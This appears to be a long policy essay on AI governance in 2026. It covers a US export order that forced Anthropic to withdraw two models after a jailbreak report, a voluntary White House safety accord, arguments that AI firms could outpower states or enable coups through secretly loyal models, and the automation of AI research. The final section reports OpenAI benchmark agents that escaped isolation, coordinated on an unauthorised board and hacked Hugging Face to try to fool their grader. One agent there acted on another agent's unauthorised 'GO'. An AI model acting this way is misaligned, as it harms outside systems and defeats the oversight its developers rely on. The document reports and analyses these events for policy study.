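The administration and Anthropic give different accounts of Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company was given 90 minutes, in a call at 1 p.m., to take both models down because of an unspecified threat to national security. Reuters' *Amazon likely voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown* reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that Amodei had "refused" to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that officials then acted "reluctantly". Sacks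 also denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute, according to Fortune (2026).

Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick at 5:21 p.m. From then on, the company needed a licence to let any foreign national, including its own foreign employees, use either model inside or outside the United States. Lutnick warned of civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic had no effective way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the government had not forbidden to use Fable.

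People still dispute whether the weakness was serious. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and concluded that it had exposed only a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It distinguished narrow jailbreaks, which it thinks no developer can fully prevent, from universal ones, which unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities and which no tester had found in Fable. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's response was far out of proportion.

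An administration official answered that other models did not threaten national security because none had reached Mythos's level. This is reasonable, since the same gap in safeguards matters more when the model is more capable. But it depends on the worst an attacker might have got out of Fable, and a demonstration involving minor flaws is weak evidence of that.

### Who got the models back first

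Senior Anthropic engineers were in Washington by Sunday, and by Tuesday the talks had stalled. Officials reportedly insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass, but many security experts say no developer knows how to build them. By June 18 the two sides were discussing a joint method for judging how dangerous future jailbreaks are.

On June 26 Lutnick wrote again, concluding that the safeguards were now good enough for "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 (quoted in Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply the model to the organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees or its own foreign staff. The list covered more than 100 American institutions, including large companies and government agencies, according to Albergotti and Smith (2026), in *US releases powerful Anthropic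 model Mythos to some US companies*.

OpenAI gave its own new model a limited release the same day. The Information, a technology news site, had reported that officials were unlikely to impose similar restrictions on other companies, so OpenAI may simply have been cautious. It had just seen what could happen to a rival that released a powerful model widely.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) partly reversed the restrictions after about two and a half weeks of negotiations, according to S&P Global (2026), which puts the change around the end of June. The June 26 letter dealt with Mythos, so big companies and agencies regained the more dangerous model before the public regained the one with safeguards.

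### What counts as exporting a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the Commerce Department broad power over technologies with both civilian and military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used the fastest method available, which also had the fewest checks. It sent an "is-informed" letter, which privately notifies one company that it needs a licence for a particular item. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. No review across departments took place in this case.

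An export normally involves something crossing a border. Fable's trained parameters stay on servers, mostly in the United States. A user in Lyon sends text to a server and receives text back. According to Reddie, access to a capability crosses the border, but the user never possesses the technology. BIS had a similar problem with rented chips, and its November rule avoids it by controlling the supply of the chips themselves, which do cross borders.

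For Fable, the government relied on the deemed export rule. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign national, the law treats this as an export even when both are in California. The rule makes sense for an engineer who learns a secret manufacturing process and could take it back to their own country, but less sense for someone who asks Fable to edit a spreadsheet and learns nothing about how Fable works.

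Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the research group LawAI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter stood on "very shaky legal ground". He argued that the powers behind it were never meant for AI systems that the public uses remotely, and that courts have treated published computer code as protected speech. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised developers and their customers to consider whether they need ways to establish users' nationality.

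Reddie finds it ironic that the law restricts developers most when they keep their models on their own servers and can still switch them off. Open-weight models have so far avoided such restrictions because nobody can contain a model once its developer has published it.

### For and against improvised control

The best argument for the order is that if the weakness had been serious, even a week's delay could have done great harm, while a false alarm cost Anthropic less than three weeks of sales. Congress had passed no law on frontier models despite years of proposals, and Anthropic itself had called models of Mythos's class too dangerous for general release. Shakeel Hashim criticised the spring request in Transformer, but he also thinks private companies should not decide alone who gets such capabilities. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants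 a legal process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts.

A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness", and that none of this would have happened if the company had paused access while it looked into the report. The source may be right. Anthropic had itself described the model as exceptionally dangerous, so it could not easily justify treating a report of a weakness as routine.

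But the government had known about the launch and raised no objection, then demanded a withdrawal within 90 minutes. It published no standard, so other developers couldn't know what sort of weakness would prompt a letter to them. Anthropic said that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies "will not screw with the White House". They might obey out of fear without becoming any safer.

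Such control also lets companies harm their rivals. There is no evidence that Amazon wanted to harm Anthropic, in which it had invested at least $13 billion, but another company that calls a cabinet secretary about a competitor's model might have different motives. Kessler denied that the order "was based on a phone call" and said that officials had evaluated the risks themselves. He told the committee that another part of the Commerce Department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, does such assessments.

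The order also treated allies as adversaries. Jimmy Goodrich, a researcher at the University of California who studies technology and security, told Reuters that it "was not well thought-out" because it stopped even Anthropic's Canadian and British employees from doing research.

Members of both parties criticised BIS at the July hearing. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the government increasingly makes policy through private letters to single companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should look harder at the agency's policies before paying for more enforcement. Kessler expected more rules on releases, but doubted that more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now know that BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process in the June 2 order. The review is therefore not very voluntary,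 because a company that declines it may face an export ban.

The argument about time supports a fast legal power better than it supports the letter. For example, Congress could let an official suspend a model for two weeks while technical experts examine the evidence and the developer replies. This would be as quick as the letter, and everyone would know the terms beforehand.

The US government kept its voluntary AI framework confidential. On September 9, a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) states that the framework "must be public" and objects to a confidential process that gives the government priority access to frontier systems.

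### The Accord

On September 29 Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for Nvidia. The name follows another order Trump signed that day, which replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official documents.

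The text is a page long. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes most of it. Each company promises four layers of control and audit:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use, especially in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also keep models from hacking or entering other systems unexpectedly.
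2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure that someone acts on them.

The clause about hacking followed incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta in which models got out of their test environments, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The government can't punish a company for breaking the Accord, which says only that it "may make sense" to turn the measures into law later.

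Trump called the document "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution". Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei told reporters the document was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). Zuckerberg thought the document should give people more confidence that each company's technology would work as intended.

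A better defence than any of these is that companies can start work on voluntary controls without waiting for Congress. The six public signatures also give investors, journalists and courts definite commitments to compare with what the companies do. An outside auditor may also find problems that a company's own staff have missed or come to accept.

The Accord leaves much to the companies. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Each company picks its own auditor, who reports to that company's board, and the four layers include no report to the government or the public. A legal minimum would let the leader in a race take more care, because it would know that its rivals had to meet the same minimum. The Accord gives the leader no such assurance, because each company promises only to have some controls, at a level it chooses.

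Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella, Amazon founder Jeff Bezos, and the heads of the chip designer AMD and the software company Palantir attended the meeting but did not sign the accord, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

The law firm Crowell & Moring compares the Accord with the voluntary commitments that President Biden obtained from similar companies in 2023. Since then, models have become much more powerful and states have begun to pass laws with binding requirements, including safety audits in Illinois. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) also warns that the promised meetings could raise antitrust problems. Plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development, and these lawsuits will make Amodei's plan for agreements between developers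 harder to carry out.

### Dates, but no penalties

On October 4 Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force, a task force of senior officials. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's negotiator with Anthropic, is a vice chair.

The task force's first action again concerned Anthropic. A State Department spokesman said that a model the company was testing had submitted visa applications, and in response the task force told all AI companies to report and correct rogue behaviour immediately. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over the companies. The task force's leaders warned that late reporting and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". Three days later, at their first official meeting, they discussed no new laws or rules, according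 to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). They commissioned a report on AI's risks and assigned Michael to build a system for companies to report incidents. The task force has until mid-February to recommend how the government should handle AI.

The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the task force met the signatories. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) and Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) report what the two sides agreed.

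| Layer | What each company will do | By |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a plan and timetable | December 31, 2026 |
| Internal controls | Have its own minimum standards in place | January 31, 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it | December 31, 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Hire one | December 31, 2026 |
| Board committee | "Aim" to meet and review compliance | January 31, 2027 |

The signatories have so far mainly agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord. Many of them already had internal safety teams, so forming one may change little. Hiring an auditor is a more substantial step, but Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing any work. The dates will at least make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word.

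### Command in June, cooperation in September?

The June order is competition in the strict sense. The government and Anthropic wanted different things from the same models, and the threat of penalties made Anthropic comply in under five hours. Users, who numbered in the hundreds of millions by Anthropic's count, had no say. By the time Congress questioned Kessler, the government had relaxed the controls.

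The order involved more than a state commanding a company. Other companies helped bring it about, and the government accepted less than the perfect safeguards it had reportedly demanded. The government also wanted Mythos for its own agencies. The difficulty of controlling AI was also a cause, since an equally capable model with safeguards nobody could bypass would presumably have stayed on sale, and this supports the direct-relations view. The rest of the episode supports the institutional view, because the outcome depended on who could take the models away and whom the government trusted to have them back.

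The Accord looks more like cooperation. Trump could announce a safety measure without regulating, and the companies avoided binding rules, although Amodei would have liked more. Neither side gave the public a part in it, but public concern probably helped bring it about, since CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026) describes mounting calls for tighter rules at the time. Anyone can read the text, and it does not stop states from passing stricter laws or Congress from passing the FRONTIER Act, a bill that would require similar controls. Because people who dislike the Accord have workable ways to object, it does not meet the stricter test for cooperation without the public.

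AI systems were not parties to the Accord, though they would be in the full version of Runciman's second forecast. The government and the companies sometimes reassure the public together. At the December meeting, they jointly repeated the government's view that AI companies' recent discoveries about cryptography posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

The confidential vetting framework comes closer to what Runciman feared. Officials and developers can use it to decide when the government sees a model and which organisations get it early. The score that brings a model under the framework is classified, so outsiders can't judge whether the government has set it too high or too low.

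## Whether an AI company could become stronger than a state

On June 12, 2026, an order from the US government led Anthropic to switch off two models in under five hours. A week earlier, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra had argued in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026) that the leading developer might become too powerful for any government to command.

### Relying on Claude for protection from Claude

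The argument begins with defence. Models can now find so many flaws in important software that developers need AI to patch them in time. Cotra expects people to also need AI against fraud, propaganda and killer drones. Eventually every country's armed forces would depend entirely on AI to protect them from everyone else's.

This dependence would not give any one company much power today. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of one another for about two years, so a government that dislikes one supplier can use another. Cotra thinks this could change once AI greatly speeds up AI research, because a lead of a few months would then mean a much larger difference in what the models can do.

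The gap in capability between two companies is roughly the delay between them multiplied by the speed of progress. If the second company is three months behind and progress becomes ten times faster, the leader is ahead by the equivalent of 30 months at the old pace. Rival models might then be useless against the leader's AI, and only the leader's own models could offer any defence, as in Cotra's example of having to rely on Claude for protection from Claude.

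The company could use this position in two ways. It could sell its AI to the police and the armed forces after training it to obey the chief executive instead of the chain of command, which Cotra compares to filling the government with foreign double agents. Or it could keep its best model to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra also worries about misaligned systems, but in both of these cases the AI does exactly what the company wants.

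### What would break the chain

For an AI company to become stronger than a state, states would have to depend on the best model, not just on AI in general. Defenders might manage with a slightly worse model if they had more compute, or if they kept their most important systems off the internet. The Atlantic Council's *Mythos, not the Iran war, is the most significant geopolitical warning* supports Cotra here, since it predicts that the advantage will shift towards whoever can exploit AI first. But it reports a senior US official's opinion that OpenAI and Google were not far behind Mythos, so a government could soon have had other suppliers.

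Progress would also have to speed up a great deal. If it only doubled, a three-month lead would be worth six months of today's progress, a gap that armed forces have often tolerated. Rivals can catch up by studying the leader's products, hiring its staff or stealing its model. Keeping the model internal prevents only the first.

The leading AI company would need secure control of its compute, but Anthropic and OpenAI rent nearly all of theirs. Amazon or Microsoft could cut off a customer that was arming itself against the government, or the government could order them to. Google fits the scenario much better than Anthropic, because it trains frontier models and owns a large share of the world's AI chips.

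For a company to become stronger than a state, officials would have to notice too late. The June order came quickly, but it concerned models that Anthropic had already announced and put on sale. People outside a company may not know what its best internal model can do. This seems the most plausible part of Cotra's argument.

Finally, the company would have to turn its AI capabilities into military force. Weapons need factories, materials and testing grounds, which take longer to build than software and are much easier to see. A company limited to cyberattacks might paralyse a government without being able to replace it. Selling disloyal AI to an army avoids this problem, because the army already has the weapons.

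Cotra considers keeping several companies level with one another, but she points out that a tighter race leaves less time for safety, as the race model also implies. She prefers two rules, with a third party to check that companies follow them. The first would make companies offer outsiders any model they use internally. That would end companies' exclusive access to their own models, but it would also have obliged Anthropic to sell Mythos to anyone in April, before other companies had fixed the flaws it could exploit. A milder rule could limit this access to the government and a few independent bodies.

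Her second rule would require companies to train models to obey the law instead of the company, with internal controls to stop the chief executive from secretly training them otherwise. This would rule out the double agents, but it would not help against the surveillance that worried Amodei in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, since that surveillance might be legal simply because Congress had never foreseen it.

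### A company with an army

The East India Company is the obvious historical comparison, because it had its own army, courts and taxes. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* (2022), a study of the records of 16,740 Company meetings, traces how its idea of its own authority changed. The historian William Dalrymple compares it with today's technology companies in an essay reprinted as DT Next's *How the world’s most powerful company was dismantled*. Between them, they give this chronology:

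| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1600 | Royal charter creates the Company |
| 1661 | Gains the right to raise its own forces |
| 1677 | Gains the right to mint money |
| 1757 | Wins Bengal at the Battle of Plassey |
| 1765 | Begins taxing 10 million Bengalis, twice England's population |
| 1773 | Parliament lends it £1.4 million and tightens oversight |
| 1784 | Government commissioners begin to share control of India |
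| 1803 | Its army reaches about 200,000 men, twice the size of Britain's |
| 1833 | Stops trading and only governs |
| 1858 | The Crown takes over its territories and army |
| 1874 | Dissolved |

The East India Company's powers began as grants from the Crown. In 1769 Robert Clive, who had conquered Bengal for the Company, told Parliament that it was sovereign there, with 50,000 soldiers and an income of £5 to £6 million a year. He did not link this sovereignty to any grant. *Corporate Sovereign Awakening and the Making of Modern State Sovereignty* finds that the Company's directors in London similarly came to defend their powers as their own rights.

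Parliament was able to intervene in the East India Company because the Company ran out of money. War, corruption, a famine in Bengal and a banking crisis had ruined it by 1772, and its directors asked for a rescue. Even then they resisted control, and they kept a majority on the new governor-general's council. The 1784 act forbade wars of conquest, but the governor-general, Warren Hastings, went on interfering in Indian conflicts until he left the next year. London could not supervise him closely because a letter and its reply took ten months. Parliament put him on trial after he came home, and the House of Lords acquitted him in 1795 after a trial that had begun in 1788. The state took over completely only after the Indian uprising of 1857.

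So the state won, but it took 85 years from its first serious act of control over the Company. In Cotra's scenario, it might have only months. The Company's army was also on the other side of the world, and in the early 1800s Parliament complained that only this distance kept such a body from endangering "the stability of the state". An American AI company would be much closer, so the police could reach its offices in an afternoon, but its systems might already be running inside the government.

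Nor did state control free the people the Company governed. As DT Next notes, Britain went on exploiting India much as before.

### No army and no currency

When Lewis and Runciman discussed the Company in 2023, Runciman pointed out that even today's most powerful firms lack an army and a currency. States have kept control of both. When Facebook tried to launch a currency, Libra, the US Treasury "killed it like that", he said.

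Facebook's defeat over Libra took longer than Runciman suggests. Facebook announced the currency in June 2019, Visa and Mastercard withdrew within months, and the project, by then renamed Diem, sold its remaining assets in January 2022. Regulators outside the United States objected too. But Runciman is right that the state won, and no government had to use force, because a currency needs banks and payment companies, and these need permission from regulators.

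His point about armies describes the present well, but it is a weak reply to Cotra, because a company that secretly controlled the AI in a country's weapons would not need its own army.

### Bremmer, Walt and a satellite network

The political scientist Ian Bremmer argued in 2021 that a few technology companies had begun to rival states. His main evidence in *Is it time to bow before our tech overlords?* is the aftermath of the attack on the US Capitol on January 6 of that year. Congress and the courts could do little at first, while Facebook and Twitter banned President Trump, and Amazon, Apple and Google cut off Parler, a social network that rioters had used, all without orders from any government. Bremmer describes this power as sovereignty over digital space, which the companies built and whose rules they write.

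Bremmer distinguishes digital companies from the East India Company, which worked in physical space and through governments that were at least nominally in charge. This comparison underrates the East India Company, whose officers in India made war on their own authority. It also makes digital companies sound freer than they are, since Bremmer concedes that their servers, money and staff are all in territory that some state controls.

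Stephen Walt, a professor of international relations at Harvard, based his reply on that concession. According to the extracts in Boston Global Forum's *Big Tech Won’t Remake the Global Order* (2021), he argued that people in an emergency turn to their government, not to the head of Apple, that companies get privileges such as limited liability from governments, and that only states can legitimately use force. The Chinese company Huawei suddenly couldn't get the chips it needed because a government blocked the sales.

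Bremmer's best evidence came later, from Elon Musk's satellite network, Starlink, which kept Ukraine online after Russia invaded in 2022. Ukraine then asked Musk to extend coverage to Crimea for a drone attack on Russian naval forces, and he refused because he feared escalation. Bremmer writes in *Why governments vs. Big Tech is the wrong question* that even the Pentagon could not change his mind.

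Whether an AI company could become stronger than a state depends on the state. Ukraine had no substitute for Musk's Starlink satellites. The United States has many more ways to punish or replace a supplier, and it had used several of them on Anthropic by the summer of 2026. Most countries have no frontier developer and are closer to Ukraine's position. They can ban a foreign model, but they can't make anyone supply it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that companies could cut weaker states off from data, compute or models in a dispute. Washington can also cut states off through the companies, as its June order briefly did.

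By 2025 Bremmer had changed his argument. States had reasserted their power through export controls and industrial policy, and some technology leaders who had once hoped to escape the state were trying to gain control of it. Musk had spent nearly $300 million helping Trump return to office and had received sweeping authority over federal agencies. Bremmer feared that state and corporate power would merge, in the United States under the influence of a few companies and in China under the Communist Party.

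In GZERO Media's *Why AI needs a global referee* (2026), he called for international oversight, saying that neither the companies nor the US government could govern AI alone. A month later, according to GZERO Media's *Lack of AI governance is a real threat* (2026), he said he was increasingly convinced by AI company employees who wanted to slow development, but he didn't expect a slowdown.

So far, the evidence favors Walt on the narrower question of who prevails in a direct conflict. Mint's *Sovereign AI, independent of America and China, is a pipe dream* describes how the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sat with presidents and prime ministers at the G7 summit in June 2026. Days earlier, Amodei had shut off his newest models on Washington's orders.

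### What the money measures

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, an annual rate of $68 billion. The US federal government collects more than $5 trillion a year, over 70 times as much. No AI developer comes close to the East India Company's size relative to its home government. At the end of the 18th century, the company spent about £8.5 million a year in Britain alone, roughly a quarter of what the British government spent, according to DT Next.

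Private investment in AI passed $109 billion in 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI researchers quoted by the Council on Foreign Relations thought it plausible that private spending on advanced AI exceeded the military research budget of nearly every country. This compares a whole industry with one country at a time, but it suggests why governments buy frontier models instead of building their own, since the industry has outspent most of them on this technology.

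Comparisons based on market value are the most misleading. Nvidia is worth over $5 trillion, about as much as Germany produces in a year. But market value is what investors would pay for all of a company's future profits, while gross domestic product is a single year's output. Nvidia can't spend its market value, and couldn't use it to get chips through Chinese customs.

*AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (Ferguson, 2026) appeared with a note that Anthropic's planned listing could value the company at nearly $1 trillion. That valuation would be based on expected profits, but Anthropic is currently making heavy losses and owes huge sums for compute. Like the East India Company in 1772, a company in that position can't easily defy the people it may need to ask for money.

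A company can buy influence within a state for less than it would cost to become independent of one. The biggest American technology companies spent $36 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2025, and retain roughly one lobbyist for every two members of Congress. The US government is also an important customer. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites an estimate that the Pentagon signed contracts worth $53 billion with large technology companies between 2018 and 2022. Such contracts make each side depend on the other, so their size alone doesn't show which is stronger.

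### A coup from inside

A few people might be able to take over a state without defeating it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought, with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how AI could help them. Coups have always needed soldiers and officials willing to go along with them. If AI could do their jobs, the plotters would need far fewer people, and fewer people would have the chance to refuse.

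Davidson and his co-authors describe three dangers. A head of state could openly have military and government AI trained to obey him personally instead of the law. Someone could hide a loyalty in a system that seemed to serve its official purpose, so that it behaved normally until a critical moment. Or a small group could have exclusive use of AI far more capable than anyone else's. The last two are close to Cotra's double agents and internal model, but the first doesn't require a disloyal company, since a head of state could do it with the help of an obedient supplier.

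Nobody has carried out a coup with secretly loyal AI, so the argument that a company could stage one rests on reasoning about what future systems could do. Its weakest point is probably that many people would have to keep the secret. Engineers would have to build the loyalty into a model, and their colleagues might find it. But it may be hard to find. GPT-6 Astra could often tell when it was being tested, and a secretly loyal model with that ability could behave well during tests.

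These scenarios also complicate the institutional view, because a state or a company would supply the power but a few identifiable people would decide how to use it. *Oligarchic sovereignty* (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025) similarly attributes much of the industry's current influence over states to the personal wealth and control of men such as Musk, Jeff Bezos and Mark Zuckerberg. Musk's refusal over Crimea is an example, since he made that decision himself.

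### How states are taking a share

One of Cotra's readers, who comments under the name Linch, replied that a partial or full nationalisation of AI companies was much more likely than a corporate takeover. Nationalisation usually means that the state takes ownership of a company. Kalash (2026), in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, uses the word more loosely and argues that it has already begun, in several forms:

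- **Equity.** OpenAI has reportedly discussed giving the US government 5 percent of its shares. India may take a small stake in Sarvam AI, a company it has supported with public money.
- **Procurement.** Governments buy AI for their armed forces and public services, and companies come to depend on the contracts.
- **Vetoes.** Governments can block exports or releases on grounds of national security, as Washington did in June.
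- **Public compute.** India pays for computing power for its own developers, the European Union is raising money for large AI data centres, and Gulf states are building theirs with sovereign wealth funds.

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the US government own half of each large AI company. Supporters of public ownership argue that the public should share in profits that depend partly on public research, energy and contracts. They also argue that no country should rely entirely on private companies for something its armed forces and hospitals need. Schneier on Security's *Build AI by the People, for the People* proposes that the government fund and direct its own AI programme. It estimates that a single training run costs more than $100 million. Anthropic alone now spends nearly $10 billion on compute in a quarter, so a public programme that competed at the frontier would cost much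 more than that estimate suggests.

Adam Thierer's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) opposes even small government stakes in AI companies. Thierer argues that competition shows which ideas work, and that if the government part-owned AI systems, officials would end up choosing which companies and uses deserve support. He prefers broad taxes and rules that apply to everyone. Taxes could share out the profits without making the government a shareholder.

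Kalash suggests that companies could give the state 1 to 5 percent of their shares as political insurance, which might cost them less than strict regulation or a forced break-up. A government that profits from a company may also be slower to investigate it. He therefore wants a separate fund to hold any shares, with limited or no voting rights and no promise to rescue the company.

British history supports this worry. About 40 percent of members of Parliament held East India Company stock when the Company needed rescuing in 1773. Parliament lent it money and passed the Tea Act, which let it ship unsold tea straight to America and undercut the merchants there. The Boston Tea Party followed in December, and within three years the colonies had declared independence. The columnist Ross Douthat sees a similar danger now. In *Algorithmic war*, he describes one path to nationalisation in all but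 name, and another on which companies take over the government in practice or become too big for it to let fail. Between the two, he sees governments looking for rules that would give them a real veto over the companies without stopping innovation.

The proposed small, passive stakes would share out money, but the problem Cotra raises is control. A five percent non-voting stake would not stop a chief executive from misusing a secret model. Full state ownership might, but it would give a president access to the same model, which is the first danger that Davidson and his co-authors describe. Linch considered this danger too, and expected the executive branch to gain a great deal of control over what frontier models are trained to value.

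Governments most obviously lack knowledge of the models that companies use internally, and they don't need to own a company to get it. The outside evaluators Amodei wants at every developer could provide much of it. The evaluators would have to report to more than one authority, such as Congress and the courts as well as the White House, because otherwise a president could keep their findings secret.

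## AI systems as actors: research done by models and the break-ins of 2026

The models that developers use internally now do much of the work of building their successors. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents also broke into another company's systems without being told to. Runciman's second forecast, in which AI systems cooperate with states and companies and leave people out, requires AI systems to be agents in their own right. The break-in is better evidence on this point than the models' research, because a model that does only what its owner wants is an instrument, however much it does. The research matters because it shows how much companies already entrust to AI systems.

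### How much of its own development Claude does

Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September 2026, according to the company's filing to investors. The average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day between July and September as in 2024. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing doesn't define a contribution, which could be one line or a whole set of changes. The filing also doesn't state how much of Claude's code people had to correct before using it. Anthropic sells a coding product, which the figure helps to advertise.

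Anthropic published a more useful measure in September, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the company reviewed internal work records, including Slack messages, and graded its research and development on a scale devised by Epoch AI. At level 0, people do everything. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", a person gives a general instruction and supervises while Claude does most of the task. At level 5, AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without help.

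By August, 26 percent of the work was at level 4, up from less than 1 percent in February, and more than 90 percent was at level 3 or above. None was at level 5, so Claude "leads" research roughly the way a capable junior employee leads a project that the boss chose. Anthropic acknowledges that AI systems may end up judging work that AI did, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* (2026).

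An outside check exists, but the public can see only part of it. Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), because it might help other developers move faster. Competition also drives the automation of AI research. The blogger thezvi writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that having AI improve AI is the company's core business plan, and that Anthropic tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this.

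### OpenAI's intern, and what people still decide

OpenAI has similar evidence. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it announced that it had built an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's research staff were getting 3.1 days of work from agents for every eight hours that people worked. In June, the agents had still done less work than the people.

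OpenAI's November update is more informative because it covers success as well as effort. Agents finished 46 percent of two- to four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that the agents were good at monitoring training runs but poor at writing the software that serves models to users. Work that looked finished sometimes contained mistakes that took people a lot of effort to fix.

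People at OpenAI still set the research priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Agents rarely do high-level planning. This division of labour may not last. *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* (The Next Web, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which Claude chose the next step at difficult points in real research projects. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

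Human supervision of AI agents is already limited. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform. One automatic monitor checks every action before an agent takes it, and another flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which people see about 50. Business Today reports that one or two transcripts per thousand are flagged, so staff see roughly one transcript in every one or two million.

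Anthropic has told investors it doesn't expect to be able to safely let Claude build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight, even if this becomes technically possible. It also warned that its measurements lag, so it might recognise a sharp acceleration only after it had happened, according to Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026).

### The test that led to the break-in

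On July 8, OpenAI set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of exercises that measures how well a model can hack. OpenAI intended each agent to work alone, without access to the other agents or the internet. But some of the exercises were impossible, and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898. The agents soon found ways to talk to one another, and 93 percent of the exercises they discussed were among those 198.

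METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board to exchange over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They took control of some of its servers and obtained a limited amount of private data.

Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answers to their exercises, but they believed that an automatic marker would also check their methods and fail them for cheating. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the marking worked, so that they could fool it. But OpenAI's marker did not check their methods, and the attack could not have improved any agent's score.

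The agents organised themselves quickly. Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) describes how the agent that started the board was running out of computing budget and passed its work to a successor with more. The successor then gave out assignments. Some agents risked failing their own exercises to get information for the rest, occasionally after others had pressed them to.

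Many agents recognised that the attack went beyond their instructions. One stopped because the task did not permit harm to outside systems, and looked for permission. It went ahead when another agent, which had no authority to give permission, posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few others refused, and one called the hacking "clearly unethical". But of the agents already active on the board when the attack took off, more than 90 percent soon joined in.

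METR's investigation had serious limits. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had six days at OpenAI. The company chose the dates they could study, agreed with them on seven questions, and could remove confidential information from the report. They could not test the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it. They had to rely heavily on another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read the transcripts. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that this model also accounted for roughly 5 percent of the activity under investigation. In the LessWrong discussion of the report, one reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent.

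The main facts are still fairly reliable, because OpenAI's account agrees with them even though they embarrass the company. The agents' motives are less certain, because the investigators inferred them from what the agents wrote while reasoning and used AI to read much of it.

### Missed warnings and later discoveries

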